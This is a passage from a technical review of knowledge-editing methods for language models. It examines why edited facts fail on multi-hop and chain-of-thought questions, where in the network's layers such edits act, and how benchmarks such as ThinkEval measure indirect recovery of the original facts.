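Fine-tuning has the highest outdated error, but little of it is reversion. The edit rarely worked even on the direct question, so in most cases the model had never lost the original fact. MEMIT's outdated error of 30.4 percent is much better evidence of reversion, because its edits almost always worked on the direct question.

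The main problem with ROME and IKE was that their models repeated the edited object more often than they gave the original answer. For example, a model asked for the tower's country might reply "London". He et al. found the same fault in their two-fact questions. When they removed the edited object from the model's possible outputs, the number of correct answers after a ROME edit rose from 85 to 121. In the unedited model, removing the corresponding word raised it only from 121 to 125. The edit had made the new object so prominent that the model gave it instead of going on to the next step. A tester who counted these answers as reversions would look for a leftover original fact, when the fault is an edit that is too strong.

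The token measure compares the edited model's answer with the unedited model's answer, which may have been false. It also counts partial matches, so an outdated error of 12 percent does not mean that 12 percent of the answers reverted.

### Amplifying what the edit changed

Sun and colleagues' remedy, DISCO, changes how the model picks each token. It compares the probabilities P_edited, from the model with the edit, with P_original, from the model without it, and exaggerates the difference:

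P_new = P_edited + α(P_edited − P_original)

They set α to 1. Suppose the edited model gives "France" a probability of 0.40 and "England" 0.35, while the unedited model gives them 0.70 and 0.05. The edited model would answer "France". But the edit lowered "France" by 0.30 and raised "England" by 0.30. Adding these changes to the edited model's probabilities gives scores of 0.10 and 0.65, so the answer becomes "England".

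The edit will also have raised the score of "London", and the formula alone would raise it further. DISCO therefore prevents the adjustment from raising the score of any token in the edited object or in the unedited model's answer. As tested, DISCO also puts a reworded copy of the edit in the prompt, which makes it an in-context method.

On Llama-2-7B, DISCO's answers to the one-hop questions were exact matches 33.5 percent of the time, against 10.9 percent for IKE. Outdated error fell from 8.2 to 5.8 percent, and misplaced edited objects fell from 17.6 to 6.1 percent. The results on GPT-J were similar but weaker. Outdated error fell only from 12.4 to 11.6 percent, while misplaced edited objects fell by almost half. DISCO seems to work more by stopping the model from repeating the edited object where it doesn't belong than by stopping it from returning to the original fact. On CounterFact,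 where the edits are false, GPT-J's outdated error stayed at 46 percent, and neither DISCO nor IKE produced an exact match.

All these answers were short and had no reasoning trace. In a long trace, DISCO would need probabilities from both versions of the model at every token. It would also suppress the original answer wherever it came up, including in sentences that mention it only to reject it.

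### Questions that compare, sort and count

MQuAKE's questions state each link in the chain. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReCoE, a benchmark of 5,037 questions meant to leave the necessary facts unstated, as ordinary questions do. The questions are of six kinds: superlative (the largest city in British Columbia), comparative, sorting, counting (Beethoven's symphonies), aggregation (the total number of states and provinces in three countries) and subtraction.

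One comparative question is whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The Blackhawks have six and the Penguins five. For questions like this, the edit swaps the two subjects' records, so the answer should change to the Penguins. To give that answer, the model must recall both edited facts, which are not given in the question, and compare them.

Hua and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu, a family of models based on Llama. They put the edited facts in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on them with QLoRA (a memory-saving form of LoRA), or edited them into its weights with MEMIT. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed from the original to the edited one, first without written reasoning steps and then with them.

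| Model size | Facts in the prompt | QLoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 24.7 → 31.3 | 8.2 → 14.0 | 8.7 → 2.8 |
| 13 billion | 27.8 → 44.7 | 8.6 → 11.5 | 9.8 → 5.5 |
| 33 billion | 39.1 → 54.8 | 6.7 → 12.5 | Not tested |

Reasoning in steps helped when the facts were in the prompt, helped a little after QLoRA and hurt after MEMIT. The smallest QLoRA model's gain came entirely from comparative questions, where its score rose from 14 to 51 percent, while its average over the other five kinds fell slightly. Comparative questions name two candidates, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time, and the rise may not mean that the model used the edit. In the largest model, scores improved on all six kinds of question.

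To find out what went wrong, Hua and colleagues split the task in two. The probability that the edited model reaches the edited answer is the probability that it recalls the edited facts, multiplied by the probability that it reasons correctly from them:

P(answer | question) = P(facts | question) × P(answer | question, facts)

Recall in turn requires that the edit worked in the first place, which gives three competences to test.

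The check on each edit was whether it made the edited statement more predictable to the model than the original one. QLoRA edits mostly passed, but MEMIT edits often did not. MEMIT also made text in general less predictable to the model.

To measure recall, Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged the facts in the edited model's traces. After QLoRA, the facts were usually on topic, but few agreed with the edited ones. The model had learned the edited sentences but did not produce them when a question called for them. Claude did not record whether the conflicting statements were the original facts or new errors, so it is unclear how much of the recall failure was reversion.

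The third competence is coherence, meaning that the facts in the trace support the final answer. In the 7-billion model, 87 percent of traces were coherent before editing, 81 percent after QLoRA and 15 percent after MEMIT. In the 13-billion model, the figures were 90, 87 and 15 percent. Written steps hurt the MEMIT models because most of their traces no longer made sense. The scoring scheme classes such traces as breakdowns, and a model that produces them this often would also fail on questions unrelated to the edit.

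MEMIT may do better on simpler material. It is designed for facts with one clear subject and one object, whereas ReCoE's facts can have a whole event as the subject or several right answers. The coherence rate of 15 percent is evidence about MEMIT under these conditions and does not show that every weight edit damages reasoning.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) still finds a wide gap between direct and multi-hop questions for the older editors, using the second version of the MQuAKE subset. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 61.5 percent on direct questions and 12.5 percent on multi-hop ones, while AlphaEdit scored 48.7 and 9.5 percent. About half of AlphaEdit's edits failed on the direct question, so part of the multi-hop failure came before any reasoning.

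Methods designed for multi-hop questions did much better. On GPT-J, CaKE, which trains the model on generated questions that use the edited fact, answered 56.3 percent of multi-hop questions correctly. MCircKE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, reached 59.3 percent, compared with 23.2 for ROME and 9.8 for LoRA. CaKE scored 62 percent on questions that need two facts, 47 on three and 63 on four, so longer chains were not always harder. This is possibly because the edits replace the whole chain in 43 percent of the four-fact items but only 30 percent of the three-fact ones, so the training supplies more of the facts the model needs. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers were the original, pre-edit answers.

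GPT-2 and GPT-J are weak by current standards, and their failures may partly reflect poor reasoning rather than poor editing. *ACE*, which includes the newer Qwen3-8B, addresses this by keeping only questions that the unedited model consistently answers correctly.

On newer models, the best multi-hop scores here come from keeping the edits outside the weights, as in the 71.5 percent that Zhong and colleagues obtained with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes two failures of such systems. Both involve the same model using PokeMQA, an earlier method that splits a question into smaller ones and supplies relevant edits. In the first, the model correctly reached "basketball player", then changed its answer because of an edit in its context. In the second, it reached the correct final answer, the town of Chiavari,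 but one of the supplied edits made Chiavari the capital of South Korea, and the model then generated a question about whether that was so. The second failure, at least, came from applying edits after the question no longer needed them, not from the original fact returning.

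## Why written steps sometimes carry the edit and sometimes restore the original

When GPT-J wrote out its steps after a ROME edit, it gave more edited answers and also more original ones. Where in the network the model recalls each fact helps explain both increases. A transformer passes a prompt through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, and at every token each layer adds to a running internal state. A layer can use what earlier layers have computed, at this token and at previous ones, but not what later layers compute. If layer 5 holds a fact about the Eiffel Tower and the model only works out in layer 15 that the question is about the tower, it can't go back to layer 5 to use that fact. Writing out the steps removes this limit because each word the model writes becomes input to the first layer.

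### One question, two routes

Take the prompt "The country of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands is", after an edit that moves the tower to London. A model that answers at once takes roughly this route:

1. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", early layers retrieve the tower's city.
2. Middle layers carry that city to the last token of the prompt.
3. There, later layers retrieve the city's country, and the model writes "England".

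The model never writes "London". Researchers call this unnamed middle entity the bridge.

When the model writes out its steps, it retrieves the two facts separately. Once it has written "London", early layers can retrieve the country as they would for a question about London.

The edited fact can also come second in the chain. The prompt "The city with the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built is" does not include the tower's name. To answer without written steps, the model has to work out "Eiffel Tower" internally and then retrieve its city in the layers that remain. A ROME edit in layer 5 depends on a key that appears when the model reads the tower's name, so later layers, which the edit did not change, may still supply "Paris". With written steps, the model would first write "the Eiffel Tower", and the key would appear when it read those words.

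### Evidence for the silent route

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* traces this route in unedited GPT-J. Under the logit lens, at the prompt's last token, the bridge was most visible in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. The earlier peak did not appear when the prompt named the entity outright. An intervention tested whether the answer depends on the bridge by altering the internal state to give the bridge's tokens the lowest possible score, while keeping other tokens' scores unchanged as far as possible. In layers 17 to 19, this lowered the probability of the answer, while doing the same to an unrelated token had no clear effect.

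A second intervention gives less convincing support for the claim that the answer comes from feed-forward networks in layers 17 to 21, which are deeper than the ones used for direct questions. As defined, the intervention removes the bridge from a network's output and then looks for the answer in that same output. If the answer then becomes weaker, this shows that the bridge and the answer appear together in the output, but not that the network used the bridge to retrieve the answer.

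Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, replaced the bridge entity instead of erasing it. For a prompt about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, they swapped the internal representation of France at the last token for that of China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. These swaps changed the answer as expected in 85 percent of cases on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97 percent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is strong evidence that when the model answers without written steps, the second hop uses the representation of the bridge entity at that position.

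Models often fail to chain facts silently even without an edit. In *CaKE*'s successful Llama-3 cases, the bridge was detectable at the last token 68 percent of the time and first appeared, on average, at layer 13. In cases where the model knew both facts but never combined them, the figures were 18 percent and layer 21. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years, which they recalled almost perfectly when asked directly. On what it describes as arguably the simplest two-hop version, only the models with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 percent. Some apparent edit failures are therefore ordinary failures to chain facts silently.

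The natural test for edited models is to change where the edit is made and see which questions it affects. He and colleagues put ROME edits into different layers of GPT-J, using 240 questions whose first fact was edited and 359 whose second fact was edited. Yao and colleagues compared ROME with WISE, which edits a late layer. The first row of the table, from *Locate-then-edit*, is for PMET, a refinement of MEMIT. The scores are the percentages of two-hop questions that the model answered correctly.

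| Editor and model | Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET, GPT-J | 3 to 8 | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 5 | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| WISE, Llama-3-8B | Late | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| WISE, Qwen2.5-7B | Late | 8.3 | 33.6 |

The question sets differ, so only comparisons within a row are safe, apart from the two ROME rows on GPT-J. Edits to early layers do better when the edited fact comes first, and edits to late layers do better when it comes second, as the layer account predicts. But when the edited fact comes second, the correct answer is the edited object itself, so an editor can also score well by making the model overuse that object. This confound could explain part of WISE's pattern.

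### Writing the fact into more layers

If a model answering without written steps recalls the second-hop fact from deeper layers, an editor can change the fact there too. *Locate-then-edit* introduces IFMET, which edits the model twice. To change Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, IFMET first applies PMET to layers 3 to 8 with the direct prompt "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits layers 16 to 20 with a two-hop prompt that does not name Spain, such as one asking for the capital of the country where Barcelona is. On the 3,000-item MQuAKE subset, with chain-of-thought prompts, GPT-J gave the edited answer to 31.0 percent of questions after IFMET and 17.0 percent after PMET. It gave the original answer to 21.3 percent after IFMET and 29.4 percent after PMET.

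The ablations support the layer account better than IFMET's gain over PMET does. On a smaller set, PMET scored 15.9 percent and IFMET scored 28.4. Using the direct prompt for the deep edit gave 17.7 percent, and using the two-hop prompt on early layers gave 15.1. The gain therefore needs both the deeper layers and a prompt that makes the model infer the subject without writing it out. Skipping the first edit still gave 23.1 percent on multi-hop questions, but success on the direct question fell from 88 percent with PMET alone to 67 percent. Direct and multi-hop recall therefore seem to rely on partly separate weights.

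IFMET lowered the share of neighbouring facts that stayed intact after an edit from 79 to 70 percent, and raised the time per edit from 5 to 9.7 seconds. Its two-hop prompts also use the same relations as the benchmark, which may make the test easier. When Llama-2-7B generated the extra facts itself, IFMET scored 26.9 percent, close to the 28.4 it reached with facts from Wikidata and well above PMET's 16.4, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

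He and colleagues attribute ROME's failures to three causes. The first is the order problem described above, which they call hopping too late. The second is that deeper edits depend more on wording. ROME takes its key from the model's internal state at the subject, which changes with the surrounding text. The average similarity between the keys for an original and a reworded prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. When the first fact was edited, success on a reworded direct question was 92.5 percent for edits at layer 5 but 31.7 percent at layer 20. The third cause is the familiar overuse of the edited object.

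Redundant Editing, a proposed remedy, puts copies of the same fact into several layers. Six copies, in layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20, raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. The whole gain came from questions where the edited fact comes second. Accuracy on those rose from 3.9 to 39.8 percent, but it fell from 28.3 to 23.3 percent on questions where the edited fact comes first.

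The side effects are severe. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring subjects for which the model still preferred the true object fell from 76 to 17 percent. A fluency score that penalises repetition fell from 621 to 290. The edited object also replaced 56 percent of otherwise correct answers, up from 30 percent with one copy. If the model names the new object for most related subjects, some of the gain on second-hop questions may come from the same tendency. A model that repeats itself this much would also be poorly suited to writing a long trace.

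### Training the model to use the fact

*CaKE* applies LoRA to all layers instead of choosing layers in advance, and changes the training data to include reworded statements of the edited fact and small puzzles that require it. In one puzzle, three people wear different colours, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book discusses Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must find the page for a certain person's country. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 57.3 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly after editing with CaKE, compared with 27.6 percent with plain LoRA, 23.2 percent with IFMET (as reimplemented by the CaKE team) and 17.6 percent with ROME.

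Yao and colleagues studied only direct answers, but they briefly discuss chain-of-thought. They argue that it splits a hard question into simple ones, makes better use of knowledge in early layers, and keeps each result in the context for later steps. They note that the intermediate steps can still be inconsistent, a problem they leave to future work. Their experiments support the account of direct answers, but their claims about written reasoning are only inferred from that account.

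Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, disputes CaKE's gains. Multi-hop scores combine questions whose answer is the edited object with questions where that object is only a bridge to an unedited fact. Editing has already trained the model to produce the answers to the first kind. On 213 bridge questions answered without chain-of-thought, CaKE scored 27 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and plain fine-tuning scored 30 percent. The unedited model, using its original facts, got 54 percent of the same chains right. CaKE did no better than fine-tuning on two other models either. Shi finds that CaKE's advantage comes entirely from questions whose answers appeared in its training text.

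Shi looked at the internal state at the end of phrases such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person, where the second hop should find the new country. Late in the network, this state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 percent of cases before the edit and in only 38 percent after fine-tuning. CaKE reached 37 percent. When Shi replaced the state with the one the unedited model has after reading the new entity's name, the accuracy of the edited Qwen2.5 models rose from between 21 and 28 percent to about 55 percent. This suggests that the second hop can work when it has the right bridge entity, and that a fine-tuned model can output "London" when asked for the tower's city but still internally look up the country of Paris.

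Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the bridge to match that state and scored 71 percent. The results for AlphaEdit, which edits early layers, fit the layer account on newer models too. It scored 46 to 53 percent on the bridge questions, but only 2 to 12 percent where the model had to work out the subject of the edited fact without writing it out.

### Choosing neurons or connections to edit

*ACE* and the circuit-based editor MCircKE both measure which parts of the network it uses to answer a multi-hop question before changing them. *ACE* works with neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks. It describes "query neurons" that respond to the bridge and activate "value neurons" in later layers, which promote the answer. Disabling 100 query neurons in GPT-J cut two-hop performance by 46 percent when they were in layer 16 and by 62 percent when they were in layer 18. The number of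 active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. *ACE* then edits the feed-forward layers that contain both kinds of neuron. With chain-of-thought prompts, it scored 46.5 percent on GPT-J and 58.2 percent on Qwen3-8B, compared with 37.0 and 20.8 percent for PMET. Its layer numbers need checking, because it places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30 and the model has only 28 layers.

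MCircKE works with connections between components, including attention heads, which move information between tokens. Zhao and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to a two-hop answer, keep the strongest few thousand, and train LoRA matrices only on the modules those connections join. By intervening on GPT-2 Large, they found that heads that mainly help recover the bridge tend to come before heads that mainly help produce the answer.

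The two studies differ on whether to edit attention heads. *ACE* leaves them unchanged on the assumption that they hold general abilities. But when Zhao and colleagues edited only the feed-forward networks, GPT-2 Large scored 59 percent on direct questions and 26 percent on multi-hop ones, compared with 73 and 68 percent with the full method. This suggests that the heads matter too, at least in a small, old model. Both methods also use multi-hop questions from the benchmark to choose where to edit. Someone who edits a deployed model doesn't know which questions will follow, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

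### What written steps change

All of this concerns hops that the model makes without writing them down, even where the final scores come from chain-of-thought prompts. Writing a step should help because it puts the middle entity into the text. The one direct test of this idea is in *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026), which covers facts written into a memory module added to the model. The model answered 13 of 50 two-hop questions correctly without the middle entity in the prompt, and 27 with it. The sample is small, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 10 to 46 percentage points, and nearly half the answers were wrong even with the entity supplied. A model that writes its own steps would also have to identify the entity correctly, which the test did for it.

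The links between the silent route and written reasoning have uneven support:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A silent answer depends on the bridge at the last token | Interventions on three unedited models |
| The second fact comes from deeper feed-forward networks | One weak intervention, plus IFMET's ablations |
| An early edit misses a silent second hop | Experiments that change where the edit goes |
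| After fine-tuning, the second hop still uses the old bridge | Intervention on edited models, without written steps |
| Naming the bridge in the prompt helps | Changed prompts, 50 questions |
| A bridge that the model writes itself helps equally | Inference |
| New wording inside a trace can miss the edit | Inference from reworded direct questions |

In the IFMET experiments, written steps helped PMET, an early-layer editor, but came nowhere near repairing edits to facts late in the chain. On 786 questions with such edits, steps raised edited answers from 6.5 to 11.9 percent, but original answers stayed high, moving from 41.9 to 43.2 percent. Where the edit came early in the chain, edited answers rose from 12.1 to 19.8 percent. This is a rough check, but if a written bridge worked as well as a direct question, steps should help early-layer editors most with late edits.

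The prompts may be part of the reason. They raised the unedited GPT-J's accuracy on the original answers only from 39.6 to 42.8 percent, and nobody scored the traces to see whether the model had named the bridge. Weak prompts are a less likely explanation for *ACE*'s results on Qwen3-8B, because the unedited model answered nearly all of the selected questions correctly with chain-of-thought prompts. After PMET edits, it scored 76 percent on direct questions but only 29 percent on multi-hop questions with a single edited fact. If written steps had turned each hop into a direct question, the multi-hop score should have been much closer to 76 percent. Either the model skipped steps, or it recalled the edited fact less reliably in the middle of a trace than when asked directly.

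He and colleagues' finding about keys may explain the less reliable recall. The internal state at "Eiffel Tower", which acts as the key, depends on the text before it. In a direct question, that text is short and resembles the prompt used for the edit, while in a trace it may be several paragraphs of reasoning. A weight edit that works for one key may have only a weak effect for another. The original fact can then return, since the edit has often outweighed it without erasing it. This applies less to in-context editing, where the new fact stays in the prompt.

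### How six restatements add up

Suppose a trace states the tower's city six times, each time in new wording, and each statement keeps the edit with probability 0.95. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If an edit works 95 percent of the time and a trace recalls the fact six times independently, about one trace in four would contain the original fact at least once. Less reliable edits do much worse. He and colleagues' layer-5 edits still worked after a rewording in 92.5 percent of cases on one question set and 79.7 percent on the other. At those rates, only about 63 and 26 percent of traces would avoid the original fact across six recalls.

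The statements are unlikely to be independent, though. Some edits are weak in every wording and others strong, which an average of 95 percent does not show. If 5 percent of edits always failed and the rest never did, 95 percent of traces would keep the edit throughout. Whether or not the statements are independent, the chance that all six are right must lie between 0.70, when no trace contains more than one error, and 0.95, when all the errors fall in the same traces.

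Copying is the other reason for doubt, since the model can repeat "London" from its own text. If the first statement is right 95 percent of the time and each later one copies a correct one before it 99 percent of the time, the whole trace keeps the edit with probability 0.95 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.90. But a model can copy "Paris" just as easily, and Gu and colleagues' tests with added passages showed how strongly text in the context can favour the original fact. Copying would therefore make a trace more likely to stay with whichever city it states first.

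A tester can measure this by labeling each statement of the tower's city, in order, as edited or original. If "Paris" is much rarer after an edited statement than in the first statement, the model is probably copying, and the first mention largely decides the outcome. If "Paris" is about equally common at every position, each restatement carries its own risk of returning to the original fact, and the calculation for independent statements is more accurate.

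## Testing whether unedited facts lead back to the original

An edit can also fail because of related facts it left unchanged. In the Harry Potter example, the edit moves him from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, the American school in the same fictional world, but the model still places him in Gryffindor. Because Gryffindor is a Hogwarts house, the model can infer the original fact from it, which is called indirect recovery. Multi-hop accuracy measures whether the model can reason from the edited fact to its consequences, whereas a test for indirect recovery checks whether it can reason from the surrounding facts back to the original one.

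### Building the chains

*ThinkEval* provides a procedure for finding these routes in a particular model:

1. Ask the unedited model about the fact to be edited, for example "Where did Harry Potter study?" If it can't answer after several rewordings, drop the fact.
2. Ask again with a chain-of-thought prompt. The reasoning brings up related facts, such as Harry's house, and the model rewrites them as triples. People delete the false ones and add any that are missing.
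3. Put the triples in a graph and question the model about each new one in the same way, so that the graph grows.
4. Extract paths of up to five steps from Harry Potter to Hogwarts, and turn each step into a question.
5. Edit the model, then put the questions in each chain to it one at a time.

In one timed run, five rounds produced 83 triples and 133 paths in about 15 minutes, including time for the human checks. GPT-4o could do most of the deleting. Of the triples it kept, 88 percent were valid, and it kept 86 percent of all valid triples.

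The procedure uses chain-of-thought only to extract knowledge from the unedited model. The edited model answers separate questions, which the tester selects and puts in order. A high score therefore means that these answers can lead back to Hogwarts, but the edited model might not follow the same steps in its own chain of thought.

KnowGIC, the benchmark built this way, has 1,406 chains. Of these, 100 are about Harry Potter, and the others start from facts in MQuAKE. Nearly three quarters have four or five steps. The 24 one-step chains are the direct questions, so the benchmark covers only about 24 edits, and many chains share links.

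The chains also differ in how strongly they imply the original fact. One asks who Hillary Clinton's son-in-law is and then who his wife is, which almost certainly identifies her daughter. Another asks which character Ward Kimball animated, which film the character appears in and which company produced the film. The answers lead to Disney, his employer in the original fact, but someone employed elsewhere could have animated the same character.

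### Indirect Fact Recovery and Preservation

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the unedited model gives the original answer to question j of chain i, and let p′ᵢⱼ be the same probability after the edit. The strength of a chain with nᵢ steps is the product of its links:

Rᵢ = Πⱼ pᵢⱼ and R′ᵢ = Πⱼ p′ᵢⱼ

Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR) is a weighted average of the share of strength that each chain keeps:

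IFR = [Σᵢ (R′ᵢ/Rᵢ)/√nᵢ] / [Σᵢ 1/√nᵢ]

In *ThinkEval*'s own example, the links of a three-step chain have probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 before the edit and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 after it. The chain's strength falls from 0.69 to 0.48, so it keeps about 69 percent. The square roots give shorter chains more weight. If a two-step chain keeps 0.8 of its strength and a three-step chain keeps 0.4, then

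IFR = (0.8/√2 + 0.4/√3) / (1/√2 + 1/√3) ≈ 0.797/1.284 ≈ 0.62

The plain average would be 0.60.

The formula excludes chains that had no strength before the edit, but it does not cap the ratio. If the edited model completes a chain more often than the unedited model, which rarely completed it, the ratio exceeds 1, and a few such chains can distort the average. The score also measures only whether the original answers have become rarer, so a model that replies with nonsense gets an IFR of zero, the best possible score.

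For this reason, *ThinkEval* pairs IFR with Preservation, the average of p′/p over the facts in the graph whose subject is not the edited subject. Preservation includes "Gryffindor is at Hogwarts" but not "Harry is in Gryffindor". An edit can therefore score well on both measures by changing every fact about Harry that leads to Hogwarts and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

### The Harry Potter case

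The case study used AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edit had a perfect efficacy score, meaning the edited model gave "Ilvermorny" a higher probability than "Hogwarts". Both the edited and unedited models then answered each question in the chains five times.

| Steps in the chain | IFR | Chains still active after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.20 | 1 of 1 |
| Two | 0.81 | 14 of 20 |
| Three | 0.74 | 23 of 30 |
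| Four | 0.48 | 30 of 35 |
| Five | 0.40 | 12 of 14 |

Of the 100 paths, 80 were still active. A path seems to count as active if it kept any strength at all. The one-step chain counts because the model still answered "Hogwarts" to the direct question in one of five replies, despite the edit's perfect efficacy.

*ThinkEval* reports an overall IFR of 0.780 for this case, but the values in the table give 0.63 when weighted according to the formula. Leaving out inactive chains that the unedited model couldn't complete either would raise this to 0.64 at most. The same calculation reproduces AlphaEdit's overall score on the full benchmark, so 0.780 is probably a mistake. The step-wise values are the better evidence, and they still show that the two- and three-step routes kept most of their strength.

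### Five editors on three models

The full benchmark also covers MEMIT, ROME, and two related editors, RECT and PRUNE, that limit how much an edit disturbs the model. Each cell gives IFR (lower is better), then Preservation (higher is better).

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.51, 0.89 | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.46, 0.66 |
| MEMIT | 0.55, 0.86 | 0.58, 0.86 | 0.48, 0.68 |
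| RECT | 0.49, 0.82 | 0.57, 0.85 | 0.52, 0.69 |
| PRUNE | 0.19, 0.70 | 0.51, 0.77 | 0.21, 0.59 |
| ROME | 0.13, 0.69 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.50 |

ROME has the lowest recovery on every model, but its direct edits were less effective than AlphaEdit's, with efficacy between 0.71 and 0.83 compared with at least 0.96. ROME also has the lowest Preservation on every model, so some original facts probably failed to return because ROME had damaged the unedited facts that lead back to them.

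As a rough estimate, suppose two links of a three-step chain are about something other than the edited subject, and each keeps 0.685 of its strength, ROME's average on Llama. The chain would keep 0.685², or 0.47, even if the edit left the subject's own facts unchanged. ROME's actual three-step score was 0.22. For AlphaEdit, the same calculation gives 0.79, and the actual score was 0.64. Damage to related facts therefore explains much, but not all, of ROME's low recovery. ROME also seems to change more of the model's answers about the subject than AlphaEdit does, though the scores don't show whether the new answers fit the edit or are simply wrong.

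The effect of chain length varied by model. AlphaEdit's IFR on Llama rose from 0.41 at one step to 0.64 at three, then fell to 0.35 at five. *ThinkEval* attributes the fall to longer chains having more links that the edit could weaken. On Qwen, the IFR rose from 0.11 at one step to 0.58 at four and was still 0.50 at five. Qwen could answer only 81 percent of the questions before any edit, possibly because Llama had supplied the facts, so the two patterns are hard to compare.

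Small differences in score are weak evidence that one editor is better than another. When the ThinkEval team repeated the test on 100 chains with three wordings of each question, ROME and PRUNE still had the lowest recovery on Llama and GPT-2 XL, but the order of the other three changed. RECT's IFR on Llama was 0.89, compared with 0.49 on the full benchmark.

Keeping the edited fact in the prompt does not reliably prevent recovery either. With IKE, IFR was 0.76 on Llama, higher than for any weight editor, and 0.25 on Qwen, lower than for any of them. Stating in the prompt that Harry attended Ilvermorny does not obviously imply a different location for Gryffindor.

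### What a recovered fact proves

After the edit, the model encodes that Harry attended Ilvermorny, that he is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts. If Harry attended only one school, these can't all be true. Correct reasoning from the last two should lead to "Hogwarts" and reveal the conflict with the first. A trace that returns to Hogwarts in this way contains no faulty inference. The contradiction arises because the edit was too narrow, and better reasoning would only expose it sooner.

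But the original fact may also have survived the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a sparse mask, which switches off selected parts of an edited model, brought back over 80 percent of the original facts it was trained to recover and 70 percent of those left out of its training. The paper concludes that edits hide the original facts without erasing them. If so, a model could return to the original answer, Hogwarts, without using the unedited fact about Gryffindor.

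Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often models state an edited fact and then deny it. Models edited with AlphaEdit did this in nearly 30 percent of cases on direct questions or on prompts that offered both answers and asked for more detail. The researchers then began an unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reply with the new fact and let the model continue. It contradicted the new fact 95.6 percent of the time. When the prompt also explained how the change happened, for instance that a diplomatic agreement had moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6 percent.

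Li and colleagues blame the knowledge around the edited fact, which still fits the old state of the world. This is plausible, but an unedited model also has the original fact, which alone could make it contradict the new one. The explanation in the prompt both gives a cause for the change and presents the change as true. A prompt that asserted the new fact without a cause would separate these two effects.

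A tester can check whether an edited model infers the original fact from neighbouring facts or recalls it directly by editing those neighbouring facts too. If Harry's house is changed to Thunderbird, which belongs to Ilvermorny, the model should no longer be able to infer Hogwarts from Gryffindor. If it still returns to Hogwarts after the tester has also edited the other known facts that lead there, the original fact has probably survived. The order of statements in a trace is quicker to check but is weaker evidence. "He is in Gryffindor, so he must have gone to Hogwarts" suggests inference, while a bare "He went to Hogwarts" suggests direct recall.

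### Spreading an edit without damaging other facts

An edit can change too little and leave contradictions, or spread too far and corrupt facts that should have stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that an edit requires its ripple effects. If Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too, but his nationality should not. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether an edited model makes the required changes and leaves other facts alone. To build it, they listed by hand, for each of 54 relations, the other relations that depend on it. Changing who someone's mother is, for example, can also change who their siblings, aunts and uncles are.

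Well-connected subjects are harder to edit consistently. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model got 53.8 percent of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 percent for popular ones. Harry Potter is extremely well connected, so his case may overstate the problem for obscure facts.

Cohen and colleagues read 200 RippleEdits failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the original answer in 20.5 to 27 percent of these failures. In the rest, they declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

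Current editors meet neither demand well. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editors on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, the edited models updated 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed and lost 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed. AlphaEdit lost 71 percent, although its Preservation was high on Llama and Qwen. These results may not conflict, because the models differ and RippleEdits includes other facts about the edited subject, such as Messi's nationality, which *ThinkEval*'s Preservation leaves out.

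AlphaEdit can also fail on questions that refer to the edited subject through another entity. In *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 edits to popular subjects, it got 21 percent of logical consequences right but none of these questions, such as one about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records after an edit to Prince's siblings. MEMIT also scored zero on them. The edited fact is used in the second step of these questions, where edits to early layers tend to fail.

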